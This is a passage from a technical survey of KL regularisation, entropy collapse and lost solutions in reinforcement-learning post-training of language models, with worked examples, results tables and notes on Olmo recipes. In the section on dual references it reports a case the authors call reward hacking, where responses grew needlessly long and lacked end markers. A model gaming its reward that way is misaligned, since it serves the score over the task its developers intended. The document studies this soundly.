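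k3 in the reward makes matters worse. It charges 0.14 for the common answer 23 and 2.39 for the rare answer 29, so the policy learns to avoid 29 and moves further from the reference. Placing k3 in both the reward and the loss gives −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20, the correct gradient. k2 is the reverse case, since its value is biased but its gradient in the loss is right. For a response of many tokens, that holds only if the code squares the log-ratio of the whole response. Squaring token by token leaves out the effect of each token on the text that follows.

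The gradient of 0.40 for k3 in the loss is the gradient of the forward KL. Shah and colleagues prove that, in general, putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL at each token, evaluated on text that the policy has written. GRPO usually applies its penalty this way, so the formula for π*, which is derived from the reverse KL, does not exactly describe the target of a typical GRPO run. The two gradients are almost the same while the policy is close to the reference. For example, when the policy's probabilities are 55% and 45%, both gradients round to 0.05.

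The training runs match this analysis well. With k3 in the reward, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of four values of β, and Qwen at some of them. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even in the asynchronous runs, where old samples bias all four gradients.

k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than the other stable setting. At β = 0.05, its average relative lead for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the lead was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use unbiased gradients by default.

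The experiment does not show that removing the bias caused the whole gain, because k3 in the loss may also have restrained the model more strongly. In the example above, it pulls twice as hard as k1 in the reward at the same β. Shah and colleagues also measured a lower forward KL with k3 in the loss, and accuracy in both settings fell as β rose. A β below 0.05, the lowest tested in this comparison, might therefore suit k3 better. A run with k3 in both the reward and the loss offers some support for their explanation. At β = 0.1 it beat k3 in the loss alone, and it had the best scores on the science questions. But adding the second term also weakens the pull, so this result does not separate the effect of bias from that of the penalty's strength either. They also found lower entropy with k1 in the reward, but acknowledge that neither entropy nor forward KL explains the difference in accuracy.

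### Direction and stored samples

GRPO's usual penalty follows a forward KL gradient on average, but GRPO has to estimate that gradient from the policy's own samples. If 29 has fallen to 0.1% of the policy's answers, nearly all of the pull back towards 29 comes from the one sample in 1,000 that contains it, and most batches contain no such sample. Half of the samples from the initial policy would contain 29.

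Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use such samples in a method called DPH-RL (diversity-preserving hybrid reinforcement learning):

1. Before training, the initial policy answers each prompt eight times, and a program checks the answers.
2. Prompts that it usually solves go into a "near-perfect" set. The threshold is six correct answers out of eight for Llama and seven for Qwen. The rest form an exploration set.
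3. The initial policy answers each near-perfect prompt once more. If the answer is right, the trainer stores it. Otherwise the prompt leaves the set.
4. During training, exploration prompts use the clipped GRPO loss with no penalty.
5. Near-perfect prompts use only a divergence loss on the stored answers, with weight η.

The DPH-F version uses the forward KL. For a stored answer, this equals −log π(y | x) plus a constant, so DPH-F amounts to online reinforcement learning on hard prompts and SFT on the model's own correct answers to easy ones. It doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory, because that model's samples were generated beforehand.

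DPH-JS replaces the forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If u is the ratio of the policy's probability for a stored answer to the initial policy's, the loss is

½ [ u log u − (u + 1) log( (u + 1)/2 ) ]

This loss is lowest at u = 1, so unlike the SFT loss, it stops raising the answer's probability once that probability is back at its original value. It never exceeds 0.35 as u approaches zero, so it does little to recover an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing.

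The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using problems from the Bird dataset. Spider is another SQL dataset. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. The greedy score, from the model's most likely answer, measures single-attempt accuracy. The GRPO baseline has no KL penalty.

| Training | Bird: greedy | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: greedy | Spider: pass@16 | Mathematics |
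|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Both versions of DPH-RL kept far more of the initial model's ability outside the training dataset. On Bird, DPH-F and reverse KL scored almost the same at pass@16, and every trained model in the table scored below the initial one. The run with reverse KL lost fewer solutions at pass@16 on Bird than either run without a penalty, which contradicts the argument by Li and colleagues that reverse KL actively speeds up the loss of solutions. Only the mathematics column supports their argument.

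Training on mathematics gave smaller differences. For Llama, average pass@k over seven benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO, to 49.6 with reverse KL and to 54.4 with DPH-F. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 65.4 to 67.7 with GRPO, to 68.0 with reverse KL and to 70.7 with DPH-JS. Some of these benchmarks are small. A single AIME competition has 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points to the score on that benchmark.

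DPH-RL changes the direction of the divergence, the source of the samples and the set of prompts the penalty applies to, all at the same time. It also stores only correct answers, while an ordinary KL penalty also discourages changes to incorrect ones. Its gains over reverse KL therefore cannot all be attributed to direction. Runs with the α-divergence, which lies between reverse and forward KL and approaches forward KL as α rises, are a better test. As α went from 0.2 to 0.8, pass@16 rose from 69.1 to 70.4 on Bird and from 80.1 to 83.6 on Spider. This suggests that direction has some effect, but on Spider a smaller one than the comparison with the reverse-KL run implies.

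The strength of the penalty also matters. Raising its weight, η, from 0.01 to 0.2 in DPH-JS lifted pass@16 on Bird from 68.1 to 72.4. At 0.01, the weight Li and colleagues chose for reverse KL, DPH-JS scored lower than reverse KL. They also tested larger weights for reverse KL, but above 0.02 the model learned no better than with DAPO. The two losses apply to different data, so equal weights do not restrain the model equally.

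The threshold for storing answers controls the trade-off between accuracy and retention. When Li and colleagues applied both losses to every prompt, pass@16 on Bird rose above the initial model's, to 76.6, but the greedy score fell below GRPO's, to 57.4. Keeping only prompts with eight correct answers out of eight reduced the near-perfect set to 8% of the data. With all eight answers stored for each of those prompts, the model scored 61.4 on greedy answers and 73.5 at pass@16, improving on both GRPO and DAPO.

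*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) isolates the effect of KL direction more cleanly. This distillation study trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, and separately varied the direction of the KL, the model that wrote the training text and the learning rate. On three reasoning tasks, with Llama students of 1 billion parameters, forward KL reached an average accuracy of 71–73% in every combination of training text and learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Forward KL also produced larger gains in pass@k.

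The difference in gradients may explain this. For forward KL, the gradient on a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For reverse KL, the gradient is multiplied by the student's probability. If the teacher answers 29 half the time and the student does so 1% of the time, forward KL pushes up the logit for 29 about eleven times as hard as reverse KL does. These experiments train only on the divergence, with a better model as the target, so they show that forward KL is good at teaching missing answers. The DPH-RL results are more direct evidence of how well it protects existing answers when the model is also trained on a reward.

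### Fixed, moving and mixed references

The reference model can stay fixed throughout training, as in Shah's runs, or change with every batch, as in Kaddour's. It can also be reset occasionally. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work on asynchronous training in which regular resets closed the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise divergence from two references at once, the initial policy π₀ and the current policy πₜ from which the latest samples come:

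maximise E[A] − β [ α KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ πₜ) ]

The combined objective is meant to address a conflict between clipping, which keeps the new policy close to πₜ, and the ordinary KL penalty, which keeps it close to π₀. As training proceeds, πₜ moves away from π₀, and fewer policies are close to both. The combined objective therefore lets closeness to one make up for distance from the other.

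Apart from a constant, the two penalties equal a single reverse KL from a mixed reference proportional to π₀^α πₜ^(1−α). Suppose the initial policy splits evenly between 23 and 29 and the current one is at 90% and 10%. With α = 0.1, the mixed reference gives 23 a probability of 88%. With α = 0.5, it gives 75%. The optimum for one round is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^α πₜ(y | x)^(1−α) exp( A(x, y)/β )

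The formula also reveals what repeated rounds aim at. Let g be the advantage gap between two responses, and dₜ the amount by which round t has changed the logarithm of their probability ratio since the start. If each round reached its optimum and g stayed the same,

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) dₜ + g/β

which settles at g/(αβ). A single fixed reference with strength αβ would give the same result. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, two settings from He's experiments, the long-run strength is only 0.005, though the first round moves no further than a fixed penalty of 0.05 allows. At α = 0 the sum grows without limit, as it does when a trainer resets the reference in every round. The mixed reference therefore works like a weak fixed penalty that the policy approaches slowly. Real training stops well short of each round's optimum, so the equivalence is only a guide.

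He and colleagues first added the two penalties to PPO, on a dataset of helpful dialogue. They used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The rate at which it chose the trained model over the initial one rose from 80.9% with standard PPO to 88.4% with the two penalties, and to 90.4% when clipping was added too.

Their full method, DAR (dual-regularised advantage regression), replaces the policy-gradient update with SFT on the current policy's samples. Each sample has the weight

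(π₀/πₜ)^α exp(A/β)

with an upper limit of 20 in the best setting. The first factor favours responses that have become rarer since the start of training, and the second favours those with high rewards. The table gives win rates against the initial Qwen2-7B model, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
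| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

DAR's lead came mainly from the summaries, and its lead on harmless dialogue was within the noise. Its gains were smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. It scored 8.54 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.43 for GRPO and 8.33 for the initial model.

Neither set of results proves that the second reference helps. The long-run penalty, αβ, is weaker than the nominal β, so the natural comparison is a fixed reference with a lower β. He and colleagues swept β and plotted reward against KL, and DAR did better than the other methods. But for DAR they plotted the weighted mixture of the two divergences, while for the other methods they plotted divergence from the initial policy. With α = 0.1, nine tenths of the weight falls on the distance to the current policy, which is usually much smaller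 than the distance to the initial one, so DAR would appear closer to its reference even if it had drifted just as far from the initial model. The change to a regression loss also matters, since a version with the same two penalties and an ordinary policy gradient became unstable and its reward collapsed.

The ablation of α gives clearer evidence that some regularisation towards the initial policy is necessary with these rewards. As α fell, scores rose and responses grew longer. At α = 0, responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked the end-of-response marker. He and colleagues regard this as reward hacking. The penalty towards the current policy was still active, so keeping each update small did not prevent over-optimisation.

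### Does less drift mean less forgetting?

A policy can also lose skills that its training does not target. Several studies have found less of this forgetting with online reinforcement learning than with SFT, but they disagree about the role of KL. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the two positions in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, argues that the KL term in GRPO can directly reflect forgetting, while *Retaining by Doing* suggests that KL regularisation is not the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

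These claims can both be true, because a run can have a low KL without a KL penalty. A low learning rate or short training may keep the run near its starting point, so that it forgets little. KL then predicts forgetting across runs even if adding a penalty would change nothing.

Luo and colleagues dispute the starting observation. They suspect that forgetting looked mild in older tests because the tasks were already familiar from pretraining. Their benchmark has five visual reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025, covering medical books, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Models learned the tasks one after another. Both SFT and reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed the learning of new tasks without reducing forgetting.

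Their explanation is that GRPO measures KL on the wrong prompts. While a model learns to read financial charts, the penalty covers its answers about charts, and its answers about navigation can change freely. They prove that the drop in average reward on an earlier task is at most

B √( H D / 2 )

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D the average forward KL per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the earlier task. The bound is loose for long answers. To guarantee a drop of at most 10 percentage points on responses of up to 500 tokens, D would have to stay below 0.00004. A small divergence on old tasks is thus enough to prevent forgetting, but the theorem does not show that a larger one causes it.

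Data from old tasks may no longer be available, so Luo and colleagues' method, CPO (continual policy optimisation), restricts changes to the model's parameters instead of its answers. After each task, it marks the parameters that moved most and penalises further movement in them during later tasks. This assumes that the parameters to which the old answers are most sensitive also tend to receive the largest updates. Update size is a rough proxy for sensitivity, and the method can fail where the two do not match. Luo and colleagues report that CPO reduced forgetting across three model sizes while still allowing the models to learn new tasks.

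Other experiments partly support their diagnosis. In the chat-only run by Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics accuracy fell by 12 points although the reference model stayed fixed. The reverse-KL run on SQL lost more mathematical ability than the runs without a penalty. But DPH-F also restrained the policy only on SQL prompts, and its average mathematics score did not fall, so the choice of prompts cannot fully explain the losses. Rehearsing correct answers from the initial policy on one task seems to have protected skills on another, at least for this Llama model.

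Learning rate is a simpler explanation for some of these differences. Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning often change it along with the loss, the data and the amount of training. Piskorz and colleagues varied the learning rate in distillation while holding the rest of the procedure fixed, and measured forgetting on seven benchmarks unrelated to the task. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average performance changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The direction of the KL and the source of the text made much less difference. In a finer sweep on an arithmetic task, text written by the teacher caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own text in nearly every comparison, the opposite of what we would expect if on-policy data reduced forgetting.

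With forward KL, the lower learning rate reached about the same accuracy on the new task as the higher one, so most of the forgetting was avoidable. A lower rate also limits parameter movement, which CPO penalises. A fair test of CPO, or of any KL penalty meant to preserve old skills, would therefore compare it with the same training without the penalty and at a lower learning rate, at equal accuracy on the new task.

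The balance between these factors could differ in reinforcement learning, because distillation gives feedback on every token while a verifiable reward may give one number for a whole response. In the distillation study, students trained on their own (on-policy) text did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task with either direction of KL, but this lead did not reliably last through later training with verifiable rewards.

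## Experiments and run logs: entropy and lost solutions

A policy can lose correct solutions to the kind of problem it is training on, as well as skills that the training does not target. Token entropy usually falls at the same time, in both online DPO and GRPO. A single update can lower entropy and also make a correct answer rarer, as a small calculation shows.

### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

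Take one position in a response and treat the logit z_v of each token v as a free parameter. Let π_v be the token's probability, A_v its advantage and H the entropy at that position. If the samples come from the current policy and the advantages average zero, a policy-gradient step of size η changes each logit, on average, by

Δz_v = η π_v A_v

Differentiating the entropy with respect to a logit gives

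∂H/∂z_v = −π_v ( log π_v + H )

The bracket is the token's log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability, which is −H. Raising the logit of a token with above-average log-probability therefore lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a rarer token increases it. Multiplying the two expressions and summing over tokens gives the first-order change:

ΔH ≈ −η Σ π_v² A_v ( log π_v + H ) = −η Cov( log π_v, π_v A_v )

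The covariance is over the policy's own samples. Entropy falls when likely tokens have positive advantages, and also when unlikely tokens have negative ones.

Suppose the policy answers the prime-number prompt in one token, with probabilities of 0.6 for 23, 0.1 for 29 and 0.3 for 27. The two primes earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.7. The entropy is 0.898. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of a single sampled token a on entropy. Per unit of η, the change is −A_a [ π_a ( log π_a + H ) − S ], where S is the sum of π_v² ( log π_v + H ) over all tokens. In the example, S is 0.098.

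| Sampled answer | Probability | Advantage | Entropy change if sampled | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.040 η | −0.024 η |
| 29 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.071 η | +0.007 η |
| 27 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.133 η | −0.040 η |

The contributions add up to −0.057 η. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0057, and recomputing it after the step gives a fall of 0.0058. The same step lowers the probability of 29 from 10% to 9.98%, although 29 is correct and has the same advantage as 23. The policy samples 23 six times as often, so 23 gains slightly more probability than 27 loses. If 29 were the only correct answer, entropy would rise by 0.024 η.

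The formula assumes a small step, fresh samples, no clipping and no penalty. It also treats one position in isolation, although an update changes the text that leads up to later positions. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version that allows for shared parameters, then simplifies it by assuming that the log-probability gradients of different tokens are orthogonal. This assumption cannot hold exactly, because the gradients average to zero over the policy. However, treating the logits as separate parameters gives the same formula without it.

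### Why GRPO, DAPO and GSPO differ

The three algorithms clip differently, but they all reuse each batch for several updates. This moves the policy further than a single update would and usually reduces entropy more.

GRPO's symmetric limits restrict rare tokens more than common ones. With ε = 0.2, a good token that starts at probability 0.01 stops being rewarded for increases above 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 but raises the upper one to 0.28, so the rare token can rise to 0.0128. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips it at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. This permits less change in entropy than DAPO for responses shorter than about 600 tokens, and more for longer ones.

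Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays within the clipping range, entropy after the update is between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high times its old value. Clipping doesn't guarantee that condition, since it only removes the incentive to push a sampled token further. The bound applies to one batch at a time. With ε_low = 0.2, ten batches that each cut entropy by the permitted 20% would remove 89% of it.

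The experiments compared the algorithms on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks were AppWorld, where an agent completes errands by calling software tools, with 90 training problems, and competition mathematics, with 563. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Those trained with DAPO, GSPO and RLOO, which made a single update per batch, kept considerably more. In some DAPO runs, entropy rose uncontrollably.

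Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found no such benefit from single updates. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO's entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero roughly as fast with one update per batch as with eight. They gave single-update methods a learning rate almost three times higher, which may offset the smaller number of updates. The base model could also matter, because Petrenko and colleagues expect even fresh samples to lower entropy when the model already favours correct answers, as a model pretrained heavily on mathematics probably does on mathematics problems.

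### Rounding errors

Number formats may cause some of the collapse that researchers attribute to algorithms. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, which has eight significant bits, before it computes the probability ratio. Near a log-probability of −5, adjacent bfloat16 values are 0.031 apart, so rounding can make the ratio wrong by about 3%.

Errors in the log-probabilities are symmetric on average, but exponentiating them makes the average ratio slightly too high. Good tokens then reach the upper limit early, and bad tokens reach the lower limit late. This has the opposite effect to DAPO's wider upper limit. However, the bias in the average is only about 0.01% in this example if the two rounding errors are independent. The measured counts of clipped tokens are better evidence, because they shifted in the predicted direction at both limits.

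In a further test on AppWorld, Petrenko and colleagues kept the log-probabilities at full precision and also trained in float16, which has more significant bits than bfloat16. With DAPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's entropy now rose, whereas before it had collapsed. They made both changes at once, so the test does not show how much each contributed. With float16, plain RLOO on the 32-billion-parameter model completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the best results in the paper, so an entropy control is not always necessary.

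### Controlling entropy

Single-update training makes the sampler and the trainer wait for each other, so developers often prefer methods that tolerate older samples. Petrenko and colleagues propose two remedies for these. REPO replaces the advantage of each token with

A − β ( log π + H )

which takes credit from likely tokens and gives it to rare ones. In the REPO-R version, β is ζ times the size of the advantage. At the largest permitted ζ of 0.05, the advantages of 23, 29 and 27 in the example change from 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7 to 0.294, 0.321 and −0.689. A controller doubles ζ whenever entropy is below its level in the first iteration and halves it whenever entropy is above. It can also make ζ negative, which pushes entropy down.

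ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit. It multiplies the limit by 1.05 when entropy is too low and by 0.95 when entropy is too high, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32.

STARE, a method by Luo and colleagues, also gives more weight to rare successes. It multiplies the updates of the least probable few per cent of tokens in successful responses by a weight above 1. A second version also reduces the weight of the least probable tokens in failed responses. Both versions are active only while average entropy is below a target the developer chooses, so unlike REPO's controller, STARE never pushes entropy down.

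| | REPO-R | ADAPO | STARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Every token's advantage | Upper clipping limit | Weight of the rarest tokens |
| Desired entropy | Level in the first iteration | Level in the first iteration | Chosen target |
| Baseline | GRPO | DAPO | DAPO and others |
| Model sizes | 8B and 32B | 8B and 32B | 1.5B to 32B |
| Reported result | Higher scores than GRPO | Higher scores than DAPO | 4–8% higher average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 |

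The results can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and baselines differ. STARE has the longer runs, with over 5,000 steps on 7-billion-parameter models and over 1,500 on the two largest sizes. Petrenko and colleagues tested whether preserved entropy helps a model learn a second task. They trained a model on mathematics and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order, with three seeds. Models first trained with GRPO did worse on the second task than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R.

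Luo and colleagues argue that a weight only slightly above 1 is enough to make entropy rise instead of fall. Their proof relies on long responses, in which most tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right. In the one-token example, the weight on 29 would have to be about 9 to do the same. Tokens that decide the answer are more like this example than like the average token in a long solution, so a weight slightly above 1 may keep average entropy steady while alternatives to those tokens still disappear.

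Xu and colleagues calculate the weights from each batch. Their method gives a weight of 1 + λ to updates that raise entropy and 1 − λ to updates that lower it, with λ set so that the two weighted totals cancel. For the contributions in the example's table, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. Both sets of weights change how quickly the policy learns from its mistakes, but not which answers count as good.

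### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Pass@1 is the average success rate, so improvement on any problem raises it. Pass@256 is nearly 100% for any problem the model solves more than a few per cent of the time, so its average depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

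*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes such losses to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. If p is the success rate on a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. At p = 1/8, equivalent to one correct sample in eight, pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. If the goal is pass@256 and training uses eight samples per problem, the paper therefore counts nearly every update on a problem with at least one correct sample as overtraining.

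In one run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems with no KL penalty. The share of problems with seven or eight correct samples rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems.

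Saturation explains why these updates don't raise pass@256, but not why they lower it. When an update concentrates probability on one correct solution to a problem, the model can still solve that problem. For pass@256 to fall, the updates must also lower success rates on other problems, through the parameters that the problems share.

To test the account, Chen and colleagues restricted training to problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct samples out of eight. Training only on problems with no correct sample raised pass@256 above the original model's on both benchmarks. Training only on problems with more correct samples tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops as the number of correct samples rose.

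This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation between training time and lost solutions. But the restriction also changes the kind of update. When all eight samples are wrong, training can only lower the probability of those responses, and when all eight are right, it can only raise it. GRPO would get no learning signal from either group, so these runs use rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group's average. The result could mean that solutions are lost because of updates on solved problems, or because of reinforcing successes in general. Earlier work found that emphasising failures over successes improves pass@k.

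The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much a higher success rate is expected to raise pass@16. The weights are about 6, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for problems with zero, one, two and three correct samples out of eight, respectively. BBG skips problems with four or more correct samples. It builds on a baseline that gives successes less weight than failures.

| Training | OlympiadBench: pass@1 | OlympiadBench: pass@256 | MinervaMath: pass@1 | MinervaMath: pass@256 |
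|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Baseline, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Baseline, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Baseline without problems that have 6 or more correct samples | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Stopping early recovers most of the loss on OlympiadBench and half of it on MinervaMath, but lowers pass@1 by two to three points. BBG recovers all of the loss, with a similar drop in pass@1. DPH-RL instead rehearses the original model's correct answers to the same easy problems.

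### Did lower entropy cause the losses?

Entropy can fall without the model losing any correct solutions. If training removed the incorrect answer 27 from the example and left the probabilities of 23 and 29 in a six-to-one ratio, entropy would drop from 0.90 to 0.41, yet both correct answers would be more likely than before.

Lower entropy could still cause losses later. A policy that rarely samples 29 rarely reinforces it, so a small disadvantage can grow from batch to batch. The experiment with two tasks in sequence fits this explanation, and so do the higher scores with REPO-R, which adds only the entropy control to GRPO. But REPO-R raises entropy by giving rare correct tokens more credit, and that extra credit could improve the policy even if entropy had no effect.

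The main studies behind these explanations also measure different things. Petrenko and colleagues and Luo and colleagues track entropy and accuracy, while Chen and colleagues track pass@k and success rates. A more direct test would train several runs to the same pass@1 while holding entropy at different levels, using more than one method to control it. If pass@k followed entropy whichever method was used, the case that entropy affects pass@k would be much stronger. At present, the better-supported view is that the same updates lower entropy and make alternative solutions rarer, and that lower entropy may also contribute to the loss of those solutions.

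### A search agent's log

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a Qwen3-4B agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The first version had no entropy control, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Verma reports that the responses in each group became alike, which left little difference in reward to learn from, and that learning stalled without any visible error. The plotted curve interpolates between logged endpoints, so it does not show whether entropy fell gradually or suddenly.

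Later versions used different controls. A large entropy bonus led to incoherent text, and a smaller one did not hold entropy steady. Raising the upper clipping limit only delayed the collapse. The fifth version used Clip-Cov, which excludes a few tokens from the update when their probability and advantage are both far above average. Such tokens contribute most to the covariance in the entropy formula. Entropy then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

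The fifth version's entropy settled at more than three times the first version's starting value, but this version also had a different reward and a higher upper clipping limit, so it is unclear from the log how much of the difference came from Clip-Cov. The accuracy figures are also uncertain. At step 750 the agent scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but on only about 36 questions. Two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

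Between steps 500 and 750, as entropy fell, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on TriviaQA and 8.4 points on another question set. Verma concludes that a gradual decline in entropy can be useful. That is plausible, but each set has about 36 questions, so the gains are roughly two and three more correct answers.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions using web pages and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. The run began with training on demonstrations, followed by online reinforcement learning. Later, entropy fell sharply and the reward stopped improving. They restored the checkpoint from step 20, including the optimiser's state, and continued with an entropy bonus of 0.005 and a learning rate reduced from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

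Their trigger compares moving averages of entropy and reward over a set number of updates. It fires only if, on several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by more than one threshold and reward has changed by less than another. Both conditions are needed because entropy also falls when the agent becomes confident in a method that works. Reward can also stall early in training because the agent is still too weak to find good answers, when more exploration may not help, or late in training because it has learned what it can. They measure reward by the score for the final answer, without the bonuses and penalties for behaviour, so that a change in how the agent searches does not hide a plateau.

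If the answer 29 has almost disappeared, rolling back to an old checkpoint can restore its earlier probability. An entropy bonus cannot, because it spreads probability over all unlikely answers, including wrong ones. A reference reset makes the current policy, in which 29 is already rare, the new reference.

After the rollback, entropy eventually recovered, KL grew more slowly, and validation scores rose higher than in the original continuation. At step 25, the agent scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of visual web research, with a limit of 75 tool rounds. The main results table lists 35.7% with a limit of 50, so comparisons between checkpoints need to use the same limit.

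The resumed run differed from the original continuation in the entropy bonus, the learning rate and the responses it happened to sample, and any of these could have produced the improvement. Tang and colleagues could separate them by resuming from step 20 several times each with the old settings, with only the bonus changed and with only the learning rate changed. If some runs with the old settings also recovered, new random samples would be enough to explain the improvement.

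A single run can show that a failure is possible and what happened before it, but not how often the failure occurs or how much a remedy helps, because one run doesn't reveal how much results vary under identical settings. Verma recommends at least three seeds for this reason. Three seeds would give a rough idea of that variation for the search agent, but testing a remedy for an occasional collapse would take many more, since three runs without the remedy might all avoid the collapse by chance.

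## Released models: recipes and the diversity left at each stage

Developers seldom publish the checkpoints between training stages. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research organisation, publishes them for its Olmo models, along with the data and code, so other researchers can measure how much diversity remains after each stage.

### From repeated collection to three stages

Some earlier recipes refreshed their preference data throughout training, much as the experimental loops do, but with human judges. In 2022, Anthropic updated its reward model and policy about once a week with new comparisons. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds of SFT and DPO, using preference pairs that came mainly from the best models of recent rounds.

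*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how AI2's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go through SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, once each and in that order. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs come from other developers' models. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This method, delta learning, needs no judge because it assumes the larger model's answer is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. The delta-learning pairs are off-policy from the first update, and because there is only one DPO stage, no later round replaces them.

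Olmo 3 comes in three lines. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips both SFT and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues list what went into each:

| Line | Starts from | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Online prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Base model | 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000, from delta learning | About 105,000 |
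| Instruct | Think after SFT | 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three GPT models | About 260,000, including GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs | Same stage as Think |
| RL-Zero | Base model | None | None | About 105,000 per variant |

### The KL settings

AI2 dropped the KL penalty from the online stage in Olmo 3. For the final online run of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a β of 0.1 and 16 samples per prompt.

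*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), by another team, trains OLMo 2 models with AI2's scripts and describes the penalty in more detail. The penalty uses the k3 estimator and measures drift from a frozen copy of the model from the start of each stage. There are two online stages, so the reference resets between them. If the code puts k3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, the penalty also follows a forward KL gradient. The description "a KL penalty with β = 0.1" omits the reset and any forward KL gradient.

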